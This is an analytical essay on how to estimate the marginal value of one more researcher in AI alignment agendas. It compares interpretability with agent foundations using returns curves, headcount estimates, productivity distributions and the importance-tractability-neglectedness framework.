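# Estimating the Marginal Value of One More Researcher in an Alignment Agenda

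## What it means to add one researcher

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its researchers work on separate agendas, each a line of research in which several people or groups take a shared approach to a shared problem. The marginal value of a researcher is the difference that one more person makes to what an agenda achieves. This figure is useful to people planning a career in the field and to funders deciding which agenda to expand. It has to be estimated, because nobody can observe what the same agenda would achieve both with and without that person.

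A researcher might have the training to work on either interpretability or agent foundations. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model and how this produces the model's outputs. Agent foundations is the attempt to define notions such as agency and optimisation in exact mathematical terms, in the hope that this will help to align systems far more capable than people. By one count, well over a hundred people work on interpretability and fewer than ten on agent foundations. The choice between them depends on how much more each agenda would achieve with this researcher than without. Interpretability has produced more and may also be more important, but neither point settles the choice, because its existing staff will continue their work either way.

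### Total, average and marginal value

Let N be the number of researchers in an agenda and V(N) the total value they produce together. The agenda's returns curve plots V(N) against N. The average value is V(N) divided by N. The marginal value, in its simplest form, is V(N+1) − V(N), the rise in total value when one person joins the N already there. For a large agenda, this is very nearly the slope of the curve at N.

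Some invented figures show how far these can come apart. Suppose that the value of a small agenda is the number of sub-problems its researchers solve in a year, and that it varies with headcount like this:

| Researchers, N | Total, V(N) | Average, V(N)/N | Added by the next person, V(N+1) − V(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 1 |

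Four researchers working on the agenda solve 18 sub-problems, an average of 4.5 each. A fifth researcher raises the total to 20, so the marginal value of joining is 2 sub-problems. Using the average to estimate that value would overstate it by more than a factor of two.

This can happen even if the fifth person is as able as the others. Suppose they solve four sub-problems, but the other four researchers would have solved two of those by the end of the year anyway. The total then rises by two, even if the fifth person publishes all four solutions. In the figures, the second person also adds more than the first, as might happen where two people can check each other's work. The definitions don't require the curve to flatten from the start, or at all. Its shape is an empirical question, although many estimates simply assume logarithmic returns, where each doubling of effort adds the same amount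 of value.

The marginal value of a researcher is the difference in outcome between a world in which the person joins the agenda and the counterfactual world in which they do not. The expression V(N+1) − V(N) captures this exactly only if joining raises the number of researchers from N to N+1 and changes nothing else. If the fifth post would otherwise have gone to another applicant, the agenda has five researchers in both worlds, and the person adds only the difference between their contribution and that applicant's, which may be close to zero or negative. The expression can also underestimate a person's value. A newcomer who can supervise students may bring in two more people who would otherwise have stayed out, and the right comparison is then between V(N+3) and V(N).

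Writing the value of N researchers as V(N) involves two further simplifications. First, N counts researchers as if they were interchangeable, though in practice it matters a good deal who the next person is. Second, V(N) is written as a known amount, though most research projects yield little and a few yield a great deal. V(N) therefore has to be an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. A researcher with a one in fifty chance of a result worth 100 units has a marginal value of 2, the same as a researcher who is certain to add 2. An observer looking back after a year would almost always conclude that the first researcher had added nothing.

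### What the value is a value of

So far "value" has meant progress on the agenda's own problem. For interpretability, that might be the share of a model's behaviour that researchers can explain, and for agent foundations, the number of definitions and theorems that stand up to criticism. Such a measure is good enough for a research director deciding whether the agenda needs a fifth person, but it doesn't help someone choose between agendas, because explained behaviours and theorems have no common unit.

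Publications can be counted for every agenda, but the count favours agendas in which small, publishable results come easily, and there is no reason to think that these agendas do the most for safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual map of the field, lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, an interpretability technique that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, and 10 for agent foundations. The reviewers acknowledge that they mostly capture work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about.

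The unit that would serve is reduction in risk: by how much does the agenda's work lower the probability of a catastrophe from AI? To get there, one multiplies the marginal progress by a conversion rate k, the risk reduction that each unit of progress brings:

marginal risk reduction = k × [V(N+1) − V(N)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one more interpretability researcher solves 2 extra sub-problems, each of which lowers the risk by one in ten million. One more agent foundations researcher has a one in ten chance of proving an extra theorem, which would lower the risk by one in a hundred thousand. The expected reduction in risk is 2 in ten million for the interpretability researcher and 10 in ten million for the agent foundations researcher. The fivefold advantage of agent foundations is due entirely to the values assumed for k, the reduction in risk per result.

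No experiment measures k, and people who agree about both returns curves may still disagree about it, partly because they disagree about how hard alignment will be. Arb Research assigns many agendas a "target case", a guess at how difficult a version of the problem the agenda addresses. It puts agent foundations under the worst case and sparse coding under the average case. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy will therefore give even an elegant theorem in agent foundations a low k. The value of k may also change as work proceeds. Half of a safety proof may protect nobody, in which case the early steps are valuable only because somebody might complete the later ones.

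### How many people work in each agenda

Any estimate of the margin also needs a value for N, for which there are some data. The most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, puts the field at about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time people count as one) in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The technical figure is about double an estimate of 300 for 2022, and the fitted growth rate is 21 per cent a year.

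The count comes with a table giving each organisation's category and number of staff, so the staff in each agenda can be added up. The ten active interpretability groups have about 122 FTEs in total, including 40 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and 29 at the start-up Goodfire. The three active agent foundations groups have 8: five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. The table lists a fourth, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with 10 FTEs and a closing date of 2024 for its technical work, so on these figures agent foundations lost more people in that closure than the 8 it still has.

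These headcounts are rough estimates. The compiler searched for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then checked each one's website, team page, LinkedIn and publications before making what the compiler described as an intuitive guess. In the public comments, several readers with inside knowledge of particular organisations said the guesses were too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, while the table lists 10. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at over 40, while the table lists 30. Other errors made the count too high. Apart Research appears twice, and an employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the work there was relevant, although the non-technical table lists 25 FTEs for it.

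A more basic objection is that the count covers the staff of organisations that present themselves as AI safety organisations, rather than everyone who does the work. It leaves out academics who work full-time on safety without using the label, and many Chinese groups, including some that do use it. It also includes some employees of safety organisations who do other things, but the researcher who raised the objection expected the omissions to outweigh these, and the compiler accepted the point. Another reader noticed upward revisions to the figures for past years and inferred that the present figure might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. That inference is weaker than it looks, because some of the revision came from a new assumption that organisations had their present number of staff from the year they opened. This assumption inflates the past figures but is not evidence that the present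 count leaves people out.

For comparing agendas, the count's worst flaw is probably that it puts each organisation in a single category. It treats all 40 of Anthropic's people as interpretability researchers, although Arb Research lists interpretability as one of thirteen safety teams at the company. Google DeepMind also has an interpretability team, but the count puts its members under miscellaneous technical research. The figure of 122 therefore includes people who do not belong in it and excludes others who do, and the table alone does not show which error is larger.

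Arb Research's own approach avoids this difficulty but has another. Its account of how it compiled the review, *Methodology*, describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans several papers and organisations. Similar methods, similar aims, or just a common set of leaders and collaborators can make something an agenda. The same person may appear under several agendas, which is truer to how researchers work but makes it impossible to add the estimates together. The review estimates 100 to 200 FTEs for reverse engineering, the part of interpretability that tries to recover the algorithms inside a model, and 50 to 100 for sparse coding, and many of these will be the same people. Even so, reverse engineering alone may have as many people by this estimate as the whole of interpretability has in the September count.

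Where an agenda's boundaries are drawn can affect its headcount more than any miscounting within them. Arb Research puts the number of people in "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of a model's behaviour through further training, at over 500 "in some sense". That one agenda would account for most of the 600 people in the September count of the entire technical field. The two figures are compatible because they rest on different views of whether an engineer who trains a commercial chatbot to follow instructions is an alignment researcher. Boundaries also matter for small agendas. The review gives no headcount for agent foundations, but it lists some closely related theoretical work separately, including an agenda with three people and another with somewhere between one and ten. Counting these as agent foundations could easily double its size.

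Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026. The closest is a partial count from March, which the columnist Parmy Olson reported in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had declined to give figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for their safety staff. The firm found 373 people among more than 11,000 employees, 119 of them at Anthropic. The Anthropic figure is about three times the 40 in the September count, but Glass.ai also included security staff, temporary fellows and people who collect rewards for reporting bugs, so the difference is not good evidence of growth in alignment research. Three of the companies still called the estimates too low, but again gave no figures of their own.

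There must have been some real growth. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to figures from the company's filing to go public, reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). If safety research kept roughly its share of the staff, the largest single entry in the interpretability total is now well out of date. More recent evidence on where newcomers are heading comes from Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), which sorts the projects offered at four training programmes by research theme. These projects indicate where senior researchers want the next entrants to go, which helps us guess at future crowding, but they don't show how many people are already at work.

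By the September estimates, interpretability is about fifteen times the size of agent foundations. If the true number for interpretability were half the estimate and the true number for agent foundations were double, the ratio would be a little under four. With the errors reversed, it would be about sixty. It is fairly safe to say that interpretability is much the larger agenda, but the ratio of fifteen is too uncertain to rely on. How much these errors affect the estimate of marginal value depends on the returns curve. If returns are logarithmic, marginal value is roughly inversely proportional to headcount, so a headcount estimate that is off by a factor of two puts the estimate of marginal value off by a factor of two as well.

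## Why average impact per researcher misleads

At least one published estimate of the value of an AI safety career used the average value of a researcher when it should have used the marginal value. The size of the error depends on the returns curve and can be derived exactly in a few steps.

### The elasticity rule

The elasticity of a returns curve is the percentage rise in value from a one per cent rise in effort. Suppose that an agenda has 100 researchers and that one more would raise its total value by 0.4 per cent. The elasticity is then 0.4. Since an average researcher accounts for 1 per cent of the total, the newcomer adds 0.4 times the average. Writing V′(N) for the slope of the curve, the same reasoning at any size gives

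elasticity = V′(N) × N / V(N) = V′(N) ÷ [V(N)/N]

and therefore

marginal value = elasticity × average value

The fifth researcher in the invented agenda added 2 sub-problems against an average of 4.5, so the elasticity is about 0.44. The table below shows the results for some standard curves, where the constant a sets the scale. The last two columns use the September 2025 headcounts for agent foundations (8) and interpretability (122).

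| Returns curve | Elasticity | Average ÷ margin, N = 8 | Average ÷ margin, N = 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, V = aN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root, V = a√N | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic, V = a ln N | 1/ln N | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Increasing returns, V = aN^1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If an agenda's total impact grows with the square root of its number of researchers, the marginal impact of a researcher is half the average at every size. Comparing two such agendas by their averages overestimates both marginal values by a factor of two but still ranks the agendas correctly.

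If an agenda with N researchers has a total impact of a ln N, one more researcher adds about a/N, while the average is (a ln N)/N. So the average exceeds the marginal impact by a factor of ln N, which grows with the agenda. If interpretability and agent foundations had the same logarithmic curve, one more person would add about fifteen times as much to agent foundations as to interpretability, but the average for agent foundations would be less than seven times as high. Comparing averages therefore understates the advantage of adding someone to the smaller agenda. This formula gives a lone researcher zero impact, since ln 1 is zero. If the first researcher achieves something, the gap between average and marginal impact is wider still.

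Where the elasticity is above 1, the average understates what one more researcher would add. In an extreme case, a project produces nothing until it has ten people, so the first nine have an average value of zero and the tenth adds all of the output. Average output per researcher rises whenever a newcomer adds more than the current average, and falls when they add less. Its trend over an agenda's history therefore roughly indicates whether the elasticity is above or below 1, provided that later recruits were as able as earlier ones and the problems were no harder.

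### Three models of one more career

In 2023 a contributor to an online forum published three short models estimating the value of one more AI safety professional in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The models treat the whole field as a single agenda with 350 people. Their author called them extremely naive, and they are useful now mainly for comparing average and marginal impact.

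The logarithmic model assumes that a workforce of an ideal size, 100,000 people, would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points. A curve that fits the description and reproduces the published result is

R(N) = 20 points × ln(1 + N) / ln(1 + 100,000)

With N at 350, the next person lowers the risk by 49 microdooms. On the same curve, the 350 people already there have lowered it by 10.2 percentage points, an average of about 291 microdooms each, which is nearly six times the next person's effect. The 20 points and the 100,000 both cancel out of that ratio.

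The 10.2-point figure is doubtful because it implies that 0.35 per cent of the ideal workforce had already secured half of the achievable reduction in risk. That is a bold claim about AI safety in 2023, and it comes entirely from extending a logarithmic curve down to zero. The average impact per researcher depends on that extrapolation, whereas estimating the marginal impact requires only a guess about the gain from the next doubling of the field, which is about 1.2 points in this model.

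The linear model assumes that growth from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, with each person contributing equally, or about 10 microdooms each.

The third model has no returns curve. It assumes that the existing 350 people lower the risk by 10 points, a mean of 286 microdooms each, and spreads that total along a Pareto distribution in which a tenth of the people account for 90 per cent of the impact. The median person contributes 31 microdooms and the person at the 90th percentile 269, so the mean is higher than the contribution of nine people in ten. The author offered all three models as evidence about an additional professional, but the Pareto model only divides up what the existing staff achieve. Its mean is close to the logarithmic model's average of 291 because both models assume that 350 people have removed about 10 points of risk.

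By September 2025 the field had grown to about 1,100 people. Under the logarithmic model, the next person to join a field of that size would reduce risk by about 16 microdooms, while the average is 111 per person. The 750 people who joined in between would have reduced risk by 2 percentage points, or about 26 microdooms each.

Every input to these models is a guess. Nobody has measured how much risk an ideal workforce would remove or how large that workforce would be, and the models assume that the risk from AI exceeds 20 per cent. Some guesses matter more than others. Assuming an ideal workforce of 10 million lowers the logarithmic model's result only from 49 to 35 microdooms, while halving the assumed 20-point reduction in risk halves the result.

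Other readers objected that most research has little lasting influence, that somebody would have done some of it later anyway, and that some of it does harm or wastes colleagues' time. Another objection was that a microdoom measures a reduction in total risk over all time. Two people who agree about how a project affects safety this decade may therefore disagree a hundredfold about its value in microdooms if they expect the dangerous period to last for very different lengths of time.

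The most damaging criticism drew on an argument that Holden Karnofsky had made years earlier at the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that when a formula built on guesses yields a very high expected value, one should adjust the result heavily towards a sceptical prior, and that most people who try this adjust far too little. This is a good reason to distrust 49 microdooms as an absolute figure, but it has less force against comparisons between agendas, because an error common to both estimates cancels out.

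### A career estimate and its correction

A 2022 table listed the expected value of an AI safety career under a range of views about AI and the future. For scenarios in which safety work might matter, the calculation divided the research community's chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, assumed to be 10 per cent, by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter pointed out that the result was an average. The commenter argued that a community of 500 people would have well over half the chance of a community of 1,000, so each later arrival must add less than the average.

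The table's author accepted the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet. The correction assumes that what each researcher adds declines exponentially as the field grows, sets the rate of decline by asking how much a field half the size would achieve, and calculates what the next researcher adds. If half the field would achieve three quarters as much, the next researcher adds 27 per cent of the average on an exponential curve, 36 per cent on a logarithmic curve, and 42 per cent on a power curve (the family that includes the square root). The halving question is therefore worth asking even when nobody knows which curve is right.

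Using average impact per researcher to estimate the value of one more assumes that the production function is a straight line, with each researcher adding the same amount. Another commenter thought the correction was a quibble because the estimated value was enormous either way. They also doubted that anyone could write down a production function for research talent, since one researcher might be a hundred times better than everyone else and still fail alone where a whole organisation would succeed, and no logarithmic curve would capture this. The doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't justify dividing by headcount, because it applies to the straight line too.

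The first commenter had suggested assuming instead that each doubling of cumulative effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. A 2026 forum post, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, takes this approach with a default of 5 per cent. It weights a new graduate's early years at 0.30 of the field's mean output and later years at 0.70 or 0.80, so a 3.6-year career before the expected arrival of human-level AI counts as 1.7 years of average research. It compares this with about 15,000 such years for the whole field.

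Taken at face value, those inputs mean the career removes about eight millionths of the risk. That is 2 microdooms if the risk is 25 per cent, or 0.06 microdooms if it is 0.75 per cent, the post's default. The author had attributed the default to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose actual estimate was 25 per cent, and had also cited a Samotsvety forecast that does not exist. After a member of the group pointed out both errors, the author warned that other numbers were probably wrong too.

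With the risk at 25 per cent, a doubling of effort is worth 1.25 points, almost the same as in the 2023 logarithmic model. Yet that model gives 16 microdooms for one more person in a field of 1,100, while the 2026 inputs give 2, before any allowance for replaceability. Nearly all of this eightfold difference comes from how each measures effort (N). The 2023 model uses the number of current staff, so one more person is a much larger proportional increase than in the 2026 estimate, which adds 1.7 years of work to all the years the field accumulates over the whole period.

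### How unequal research output is

Correcting for elasticity gives the value of one more researcher whose output equals the mean. Most researchers produce less than the mean because a minority produces a large part of the total. Alfred Lotka observed in 1926 that the number of authors who write n papers in a field is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Counting only authors with up to ten papers, about 155 people wrote 294 papers, a mean of 1.9, but nearly two thirds of them wrote just one. Later work showed that the exponent varies by discipline.

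Modern data are similarly uneven. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, cite their earlier finding that the top 1 per cent of Polish scientists produced about 10 per cent of the country's research and the top 10 per cent produced about half, and that these shares changed little over three decades. Kwiek (2025), in *The European research elite*, found that the top 10 per cent produced almost half of the output in a sample of 17,211 academics across 11 countries. If a tenth of researchers produce half of the output, the rest produce, on average, about 56 per cent of the overall mean.

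The skew is milder among people who stay in research. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd estimate that among scientists with long careers, the top 1 per cent write 4 per cent of the papers and receive about 7 per cent of the citations. They estimate that in jobs such as cooking, the top 1 per cent of workers produce 3.7 per cent of output. The Polish figures are probably higher because they include many people who publish only occasionally. The staff of an alignment agenda fall somewhere between the Polish researchers and the long-career scientists, since they include newcomers but not people who have left.

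Paper counts are a poor measure of how productive a researcher would be with the same resources as everyone else. For *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Professors who would give up more presumably expect to produce more research with the extra money or time. Within broad fields, the researcher at the 90th percentile of estimated productivity was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. In narrower fields, with further controls, the ratio was about 29.

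*Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) reports that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, best fits publication counts. If productivity is also lognormal, a 90/10 ratio of 29 puts the mean at 2.4 times the median, and a ratio of 52 puts it at 3.3 times. Bertolotti and colleagues regard their estimates as plausible upper bounds because they rest on hypothetical choices and researchers' beliefs about themselves.

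None of this evidence supports a distribution as lopsided as the one in the 2023 Pareto model. If the top tenth contributed half of the impact instead of 90 per cent, the median person in that model would account for roughly 130 microdooms rather than 31. Impact on AI risk may be more concentrated than papers or citations, but nobody has data on that.

### Whether citations exaggerate differences in ability

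Citations are the usual proxy for the value of research, and they probably exaggerate the differences between researchers. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists get more credit than lesser-known colleagues for comparable work. *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations* (2026) points to studies in neuroscience, political science, astronomy and physics in which women received fewer citations than men for similar work.

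Early luck can also compound. In one study of research funding, applicants who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly missed it, according to *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026). *Causal asymmetry* also found that inequality in publication counts rises with career age. If researchers differed only in a fixed rate of output, the relative gaps between them should stay about the same, so the rise suggests that advantages accumulate.

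Citation counts can also overstate a paper's marginal value, because they measure how credit was shared out. When two papers report similar results, most later authors may cite the slightly better or better-known one. If that paper had never appeared, they would have cited the other and lost little.

Still, luck and reputation don't explain all of the differences. One model of scientific careers treats each paper's impact as luck multiplied by a stable personal factor, and it reproduces the pattern of impact across about 2,900 physicists' careers. *Chance, Persistent Advantage* warns against reading the stable factor as ability, partly because it may reflect how well people promote their work. That objection is weaker for a test taken before a career begins. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, summarises the review by Daniel and Todd in *How much do people differ in productivity?*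 (2021). The summary notes that scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later publications. It concludes that expected output is unequal in science too, though less so than past output suggests.

### Starting from the median entrant

The elasticity rule extends easily to researchers of unequal productivity. Let q be the output that one can expect from a newcomer and q̄ the mean output of the people already in the agenda. If N counts effort weighted by productivity, then

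marginal value = elasticity × average value × (q / q̄)

The ratio q/q̄ represents personal fit, or how productive a person would be in a role compared with others who might fill it. The ratio is hard to estimate before there is much evidence.

Average impact per researcher can mislead because a newcomer is not a random draw from the field. A few established people raise the mean considerably, and some of their lead comes from advantages accumulated over a career. People who are likely to join them often have early evidence of their ability, such as published research or a place on a highly selective doctoral programme. Someone without such evidence is less likely to reach the top than a random member of the field. The argument for the figure of 1 in the 2022 table is that people who know nothing about where they will fall should treat themselves as a random draw, which would make their expected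 output equal to the mean.

A better starting point is the expected output of the median entrant, the newcomer whose prospects are in the middle of the range. This is higher than the median of what researchers actually produce, because even middling prospects include some chance of a large success. Suppose that output is lognormal, that the top tenth of researchers produce half of it, and that differences visible in advance account for half of the variance in the logarithm of output, with luck accounting for the rest. The median entrant's expected output is then about two thirds of the mean. The even split between visible differences and luck is a guess, and if visible differences account for more of the variance, the median entrant falls further below the mean.

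*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* uses a much lower figure, 0.30 for the first two years, taken from Svein Kyvik's 1989 study of Norwegian universities. In that study, the less productive half of tenured staff wrote 15 per cent of the publications, so their output per person was 0.30 of the mean. This is a poor measure of how slow beginners are, though they may well be slow. The figure comes from tenured staff, and the lower half of a ranking by past output includes able people who had bad luck.

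Evidence of fit then raises or lowers the estimate. Under the same assumptions, a person at the 90th percentile of prospects can expect about 3.2 times the output of the median entrant, and a person at the 10th percentile about 0.3 times. In the logarithmic model with 1,100 people, the estimate of 16 microdooms becomes about 10 for the median entrant, 33 for the stronger candidate and 3 for the weaker one. 80,000 Hours suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply expected output several times, which looks somewhat generous. Under these assumptions, moving from the 80th to the 95th doubles expected output, and even with perfect foresight the multiple would be only 2.8.

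Much of this variation in productivity cancels out when a researcher chooses between agendas. Someone who would be three times as productive as the median entrant in both interpretability and agent foundations has no reason on that account to prefer either. Only the difference in fit matters, and it can be large. Someone at the 90th percentile of prospects in interpretability and the 10th in agent foundations would be about ten times as productive, relative to the median entrant, in interpretability as in agent foundations. That would offset most of the fifteenfold advantage that agent foundations, the less crowded agenda, has on a shared logarithmic curve.

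## Importance, tractability and neglectedness as a formula for the margin

The fifteenfold advantage of agent foundations rests on the assumption that both agendas have the same returns curve, which may be false. A full solution to one agenda's problem might be worth far more than a full solution to the other's, or might be much easier to reach. The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework has a separate factor for each of these differences. It is popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and 80,000 Hours uses a version of it to rank global problems. With the right units, the three factors multiply to give marginal value exactly, though many people use them only as headings for a discussion.

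### The three factors and their units

In the exact version, importance is the value gained for each per cent of the problem solved. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that one per cent more effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra person increases the effort. The intermediate units cancel:

(value ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more effort) × (% more effort ÷ extra person) = value ÷ extra person

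Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full solution to an agenda's problem would lower existential risk by one percentage point, which is 10,000 microdooms. Solving each per cent of the problem is then worth 100 microdooms. Suppose also that one per cent more effort would solve 0.14 per cent of the problem, and that the agenda has 50 researchers, so one more person raises effort by 2 per cent. That person's work is then worth 100 × 0.14 × 2, or 28 microdooms.

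To connect this with the returns curve, let W be the value of a full solution, and write shares and increases as fractions instead of percentages. Then

importance = W

tractability = V′(N) × N / W

neglectedness = 1/N

The product of importance, tractability and neglectedness is V′(N), the slope of the returns curve. W and N cancel, so the formula holds for a curve of any shape, though the numbers people put into it may be wrong. It is worth using only if the three factors are easier to estimate than the slope.

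Tractability depends on how many people already work on a problem as well as on the problem itself. It stays constant as an agenda grows only if V′(N) × N stays constant, which is true only of logarithmic curves. The table compares interpretability and agent foundations, assuming they have the same returns curve and the same value of W and differ only in headcount.

| Shared returns curve | Tractability at N = 122 ÷ tractability at N = 8 | Marginal value at N = 8 ÷ marginal value at N = 122 |
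|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 15 |
| Square root | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Straight line | 15 | 1 |

On a square-root curve, a newcomer would add about 4 times as much to agent foundations as to interpretability, but someone who assumed equal tractability would expect 15 times as much.

Many estimates state tractability as the share of a problem that doubling the effort would solve. On a logarithmic curve, each extra one per cent of the original effort achieves slightly less than the one before, so a doubling solves only about 70 times as much as the first one per cent does. A figure of 10 per cent per doubling therefore corresponds to 0.14 per cent of the problem for one per cent more effort, rather than the 0.10 per cent found by dividing by 100.

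### Interpretability against agent foundations

Agent foundations has 8 FTEs and interpretability has about 122, so one more person raises effort by 12.5 per cent in agent foundations and 0.8 per cent in interpretability. The crowding term therefore favours agent foundations by about 15 to 1, and interpretability is the better choice only if its importance times tractability is more than 15 times that of agent foundations. If fully solving either problem were worth 10,000 microdooms and doubling effort would solve 10 per cent of it, the next researcher would add about 180 microdooms in agent foundations and 12 in interpretability.

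Different assumptions easily reverse this result. Suppose that doubling interpretability from 122 people to 244 would still solve 10 per cent of its problem, while doubling agent foundations from 8 to 16 would solve 2 per cent. One more researcher is then worth more in interpretability if a full solution there is worth slightly more than three times as much as one in agent foundations. Whether it is worth that much depends on how hard one expects alignment to be, as does the conversion rate k.

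*Expert Survey* asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical AI safety and security. The areas rated most promising included tests for specific dangerous capabilities, research on how abilities emerge as models grow, and oversight of AI agents. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, so the product of the two ratings can vary only from 1 to 25, and hardly any pair of areas could differ by a factor of 15 even if their true values did. The survey also encouraged experts to rate only areas they knew, so many ratings probably came from people with a stake in the area.

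Dividing a tractability rating by headcount may also count crowding twice. The tractability question was how much progress 10 million dollars could bring, and that sum would be a much larger proportional increase for an agenda with eight people than for one with 122. A high rating may therefore already reflect low crowding.

### Counting the crowd by field, agenda or sub-problem

The ratio of 15 also depends on whether people are counted by agenda or by field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a revised version of the September headcount, counts 604 people in technical AI safety. At the field level, interpretability and agent foundations are equally crowded because both are part of technical AI safety.

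Arb Research estimates headcounts for narrower lines of work. One is model diffing, an area of interpretability in which researchers look for what changes inside a model when developers train it further. Others are theoretical. Researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda are trying to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems. Those working on tiling agents study how a system could modify itself and keep its goals, and those working on natural abstractions study how minds form concepts and whether one mind's concepts can be translated into another's.

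| What N counts | Interpretability side | Theoretical side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole technical field | 604 | 604 | 1 |
| Interpretability and agent foundations | 122 | 8 | 15 |
| Reverse engineering and the learning-theoretic agenda | 100–200 | 3 | 33–67 |
| Sparse coding and tiling agents | 50–100 | 1–10 | 5–100 |
| Model diffing and natural abstractions | 10–30 | 1–10 | 1–30 |

These ratios are consistent because importance and tractability also change with the boundary. If one splits interpretability into ten equal sub-problems with about 12 people each, every sub-problem is ten times as neglected as the whole agenda and a tenth as important, so the value of the next person stays the same. A finer count improves the estimate only when some sub-problems have more value left per researcher than others.

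Counting effort by field does not help in choosing between agendas. Tractability at that level describes the effect of growing the whole field by one per cent, with the extra effort spread across every agenda, whereas a new researcher joins only one.

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues for the narrow count, which covers the people or dollars going into a particular solution instead of into the problem as a whole. For instance, hundreds of millions of dollars a year go towards preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that goes towards ways of producing food in a nuclear winter. A second example is less convincing. The post presents preserving rainforests as a response to climate change that only a few organisations pursue, but a commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy has as much funding as natural solutions. A narrower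 category makes it easier to overlook people who are already working in it under another name.

Another commenter, who worked in biotechnology, described a company that builds sensors from aptamers, molecules that recognise other molecules. The company has almost no competitors among aptamer firms but many among firms that sell tests of any kind. Research on natural abstractions is in a similar position. Its supporters hope to use a theory of concepts to inspect an AI system's goals, and many interpretability researchers hope to do the same by other means. If the interpretability researchers succeed, the theory loses some of its value, so counting only the one to ten people who work on natural abstractions understates the crowding.

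The right level also depends on how long the choice will last. One reply to the post pointed out that the best solutions change too fast for career planning, whereas a person can aim at a broader cause for five, ten or even twenty years. It makes sense to count by sub-problem for a six-month project and by agenda for a doctorate.

### How much tractability can vary

Problems can easily differ in importance or neglectedness by a factor of thousands. One forum contributor argued that they rarely differ so much in tractability, at least if returns are roughly logarithmic. If doubling the effort on a baseline problem would solve 10 per cent of it in expectation, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present effort, to reach 10 per cent. The contributor thought that with 1,000 times the effort, humanity would have far better than a 10 per cent chance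 of founding a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in number theory. Most solvable problems should therefore be at least a tenth as tractable as the baseline.

One doubling of resources would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline. Few important and neglected problems are that tractable. For most problems worth considering, each doubling should therefore solve between 1 and 100 per cent of the problem, a 100-fold range. The scales that 80,000 Hours used allowed tractability to vary 10,000-fold, importance over eight orders of magnitude, and neglectedness over six.

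If this is right, it rules out extreme claims about agendas but doesn't settle the comparison between interpretability and agent foundations. Doubling the effort might solve 20 per cent of one problem and 1 per cent of the other, and that difference would outweigh the crowding term.

The contributor allowed for several exceptions. Some problems have linear returns, such as clearing a pile of rubbish from a backyard load by load. Each extra worker then makes the same progress however many others there are, so the estimate should leave out neglectedness and multiply importance by the share of the problem that each worker solves. A commenter objected that only so many workers and trucks fit into a backyard. Other problems may be unsolvable in principle, such as teleportation if the laws of physics forbid it.

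The most important exception for agent foundations is a problem with no plan of attack. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said that he and his colleagues never worked on time travel or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. A commenter linked this to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the agent foundations group that ended its technical work in 2024. Rob Bensinger had said that the institute saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem of AI risk. If that is true of agent foundations as a whole, doubling the effort might solve far less than 1 per cent of the problem, and being fifteen times less crowded would be worth little. The remaining researchers could answer that they are trying to find the plan of attack by defining the concepts any such plan would need. This is perhaps the main crux between the two agendas, and comparing how many researchers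 each has cannot resolve it.

Commenters also questioned the general argument. One called logarithmic returns an ignorance prior, which people should abandon once they know a problem's structure. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, yet doubling spending from 1 million dollars to 2 million would plainly have achieved almost nothing, because supplying billions of people costs far more. Doubling it from 100 billion to 200 billion would have made a real difference.

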